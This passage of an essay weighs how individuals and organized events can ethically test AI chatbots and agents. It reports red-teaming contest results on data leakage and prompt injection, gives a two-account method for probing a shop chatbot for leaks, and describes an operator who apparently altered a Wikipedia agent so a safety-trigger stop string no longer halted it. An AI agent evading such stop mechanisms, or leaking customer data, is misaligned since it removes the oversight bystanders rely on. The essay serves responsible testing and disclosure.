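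If a test takes place in a community, that community's rules should come first, because any harm would fall on the people who wrote them. A shop's customers have no such rules, so they are better protected by journalists' rule of having evidence before they start and security researchers' rule about when to stop than by anything in the terms of service.

### Testing together instead

People who want to test AI can also join an event whose organizers have arranged the targets and the permission. The best-known early one took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a later American event open to any adult resident. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal film spoilers. Some of the top scorers then attacked office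 software that its owners had submitted for testing. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for the nonprofit that ran these events, argue that other countries could copy the model, though they describe its design in much more detail than its results.

Singapore has published more results. In January 2026 its digital regulator, IMDA, brought together more than 80 testers from 14 countries to find out whether AI applications leak secrets. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), the applications were simulated and each contained a planted phrase, different for every tester, so nobody's real data was at risk. Attacks that exploited the way a model splits up text worked 22% of the time in English and 53% in the other languages. Attacks that relied on social or cultural cues succeeded more often in English, at 38% compared with 26% elsewhere.

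An earlier round in 2024 tested for cultural bias. Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the biased answers took only one prompt, which suggests that ordinary users could run into them without trying. Contests for more determined attackers can also be contained. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants attacked AI agents that had only simulated tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people produced 8,648 successful attacks in a later contest.

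Companies can bring their own products to be tested. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes how the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, put a staff chatbot into a testing program in Singapore. The chatbot was supposed to explain insurance and perks. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named particular shares in a way that could be taken as investment advice.

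But a hobbyist can't enter somebody else's shop in such a program. The owner decides whether to take part, and the organizers choose the questions. *Experimental Publics*, a study based on 28 interviews and on observation at DEF CON, distinguishes feedback that helps a company improve its system from feedback that lets the public oversee the company. Organized events are well suited to the first kind. Companies that would rather not know about a flaw are unlikely to volunteer, and lone testers have the most reason to examine those companies. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also ask whether the public at these events is being protected or is "a resource being used".

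Events are therefore a good first choice for general questions, such as whether chatbots leak more in Khmer than in English. Someone who suspects a problem with one live product will probably still have to test it alone.

### A procedure for acting alone

The five sources overlap enough to suggest eight steps. Some of them have wide support, and others are still in dispute.

1. Name who could pay. Before starting, write down the suspicion, the evidence for it, and who else might lose money, time, privacy or a fair chance. Computing guidance such as the Menlo Report supports this, and the press code requires the written reasons. People disagree about how remote a loss has to be before a tester can ignore it.

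2. Try a contained design first. This is probably the most widely accepted step. The press allows deception only when nothing else will work, and the kernel developers leave people free to study public material.

3. Use your own accounts and people who have agreed. Hardly anyone disputes the part about accounts. Consent is more contentious, since kernel developers insist on it while newspapers and conference organizers sometimes test people secretly. Those organizations at least have an editor or a committee to question the plan. A person acting alone doesn't, which is a good reason to follow the stricter rule.

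4. Limit the size and duration. Set a maximum number of attempts and an end date in advance. The principle is widely accepted, but there are no agreed numbers. One open-source project asks people to have no more than three proposed changes open at a time, and a similar cap would have spared most of the people whom AI Village's agents emailed.

5. Label the agent or the content. This is contested. Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of AI policies require disclosure, 4.6% say it is unnecessary and the rest are silent. A label can also ruin a test of whether people or chatbots notice a fake. In that case, the tester can tell someone in charge beforehand and add the label as soon as the test ends. A label should name a person whom others can reach.

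6. Keep a way to stop. Everyone seems to agree that the tester should have one, but it is less clear whether bystanders should too. An editor silenced TomWikiAssist with a string of characters that triggers safety features in the underlying model. The same trick failed a few days later, and The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. If so, the operator disabled the only brake that Wikipedia's volunteers had. Operators do have some reason to resist a switch that any passing stranger can use, but they can at least answer messages asking them to stop.

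7. Repair and notify. Undo whatever can be undone, and tell whoever can fix the flaw. That much is standard practice among security researchers. There is less agreement about when to tell the people affected, or whether the tester or the company should do it.

8. Publish what bystanders bore. A write-up should state how many strangers the test reached and what it cost them, as far as the tester knows. Few people do this, although some academic conferences come close to requiring it. A tester may reasonably fear that such an admission will invite a lawsuit. But without it, the next person can't tell whether the experiment is worth repeating.

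### A shop's chatbot

Suppose a hobbyist asks a shop's chatbot where her parcel is, and it mentions a delivery to a town she has never visited. The chatbot may have made the town up, or it may be revealing another customer's order. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) calls leaks of sensitive data a key risk for organizations that use AI agents, and customer service is among its examples.

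The quickest check would be to change a digit in her order number and ask about that order. If it worked, she would see what a stranger had bought, and perhaps the stranger's address.

She can instead open two accounts with different email addresses, payment cards and delivery addresses, and use each in a separate browser so that the shop is less likely to treat them as one customer. From account A she orders an unusual combination of items, such as three purple doorstops and a fish kettle. Then she signed in to account B, gives the chatbot A's order number and asks what was in the parcel. A chatbot might make up a town, but it is very unlikely to make up this order. If it names these items, it has revealed one customer's order to another, without exposing anyone's data but hers.

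She learns less from a refusal. IMDA found that identical prompts sometimes leaked a secret and sometimes didn't, so she should ask more than once. If the chatbot leaks on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, one attempt will miss the flaw 90% of the time, but thirty will all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If the leak rate is only 1%, she has a 74% chance of seeing no leak in thirty attempts. Thirty refusals would therefore make a common leak unlikely without ruling out a rare one. She could spread the attempts over three evenings and vary the wording a little.

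She should avoid open-ended requests such as "list today's orders", which could show her other people's orders. If the chatbot transfers her to an employee, she should end the chat, because her test shouldn't take up that person's time. If a stranger's details appear anyway, she should stop, keep no copy, and note only what kind of information it was and when she saw it.

Once the fish kettle has come up twice, she has her answer. She doesn't need to try 50 other order numbers to find out how many customers are at risk, because the shop can get a much better estimate from its own records. Even if only a tenth of the 50 worked, she would see five strangers' purchases and still have only a rough estimate. If she worries that her two accounts are linked, she can ask about a friend's order with the friend's permission.

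She would need the shop's permission to try a stranger's order number, to send thousands of automated questions, or to see whether the chatbot will cancel or redirect an order that isn't hers. The chatbot's supplier might have to agree too, and the shop should provide invented customer records for her to look up.

A newspaper reporter could run the two-account test under the press code. IPSO once considered the case of a reporter who visited a shop selling cannabis flowers and behaved like any other customer. It called this a very low level of subterfuge, partly because she hadn't invented an identity or seen anything closed to the public. Trying strangers' order numbers would be harder to defend, because Clause 10 also bars journalists from accessing digitally held information without consent unless they can show a public interest.

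The hobbyist then sends the shop the exact wording she used, the times and both order numbers, and suggests switching off order lookups until the problem is fixed. If nobody replies, she can go to the chatbot's supplier or a data protection regulator. When she eventually publishes, she will have little to report about bystanders. Somebody had to pack two ordinary orders, and she saw no strangers' data. The test may have broken a rule against holding two accounts, but probably no customer would mind.

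### Objections to having rules

Because attackers ignore rules, a rule could reduce the number of people who look for flaws without reducing the number who exploit them. This is a serious objection to requiring an ethics board's approval or the provider's permission, either of which might have stopped the fish kettle test, but it is a weak one to the procedure above. Following that procedure took the hobbyist two orders and three evenings.

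Careless tests can also make life harder for honest testers. Hora and colleagues quote one project, PocketBase, that temporarily stopped accepting code from anyone except existing collaborators because of AI-generated spam. This also shut out any newcomer with a good bug fix.

The complaint that rules favor insiders is also fair. A newcomer may never have heard of the Wikipedia noticeboard where researchers are expected to discuss their plans. Singapore's 2026 testers came by invitation through partner institutes. Communities could help by publishing one address for proposals and promising an answer within a week or two. But dropping the rules would help outsiders who run tests and hurt bystanders, who are usually even further removed from the community. The shop's customers don't know that there is a test, let alone where to object to it.

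Tests that risk only small harms need little procedure, and nobody should have to write a plan before asking a chatbot a question at home. IPSO judges deception on a sliding scale, and the same approach works here. Someone who thinks for a minute and correctly concludes that the test affects nobody else can skip most of the eight steps.

But small harms add up, for example if a thousand testers email the same programmer. If a community has said it doesn't want something, a tester should take that as evidence that the harm is bigger than it looks.

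Finally, some people argue that companies fix flaws only when somebody embarrasses them. The evidence is mostly individual cases, but there are enough of them to take the argument seriously. Companies have failed to act on private reports, and several chatbots began giving correct answers about bixonimania only after Nature wrote about it. This is a good reason to give companies a deadline and publish the flaw when it passes.

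Publicity is a much weaker reason to involve bystanders. The tester's own order for a fish kettle would embarrass the shop about as much as a stranger's order would, and the shop couldn't reply that the tester had invaded its customers' privacy. Cathedral gave Anthropic a chance to make that kind of reply, and some of the coverage was about whether Cathedral had followed the rules. A live stunt may get more attention than a careful test using two accounts, as Germain's did, but his put almost nobody at risk.
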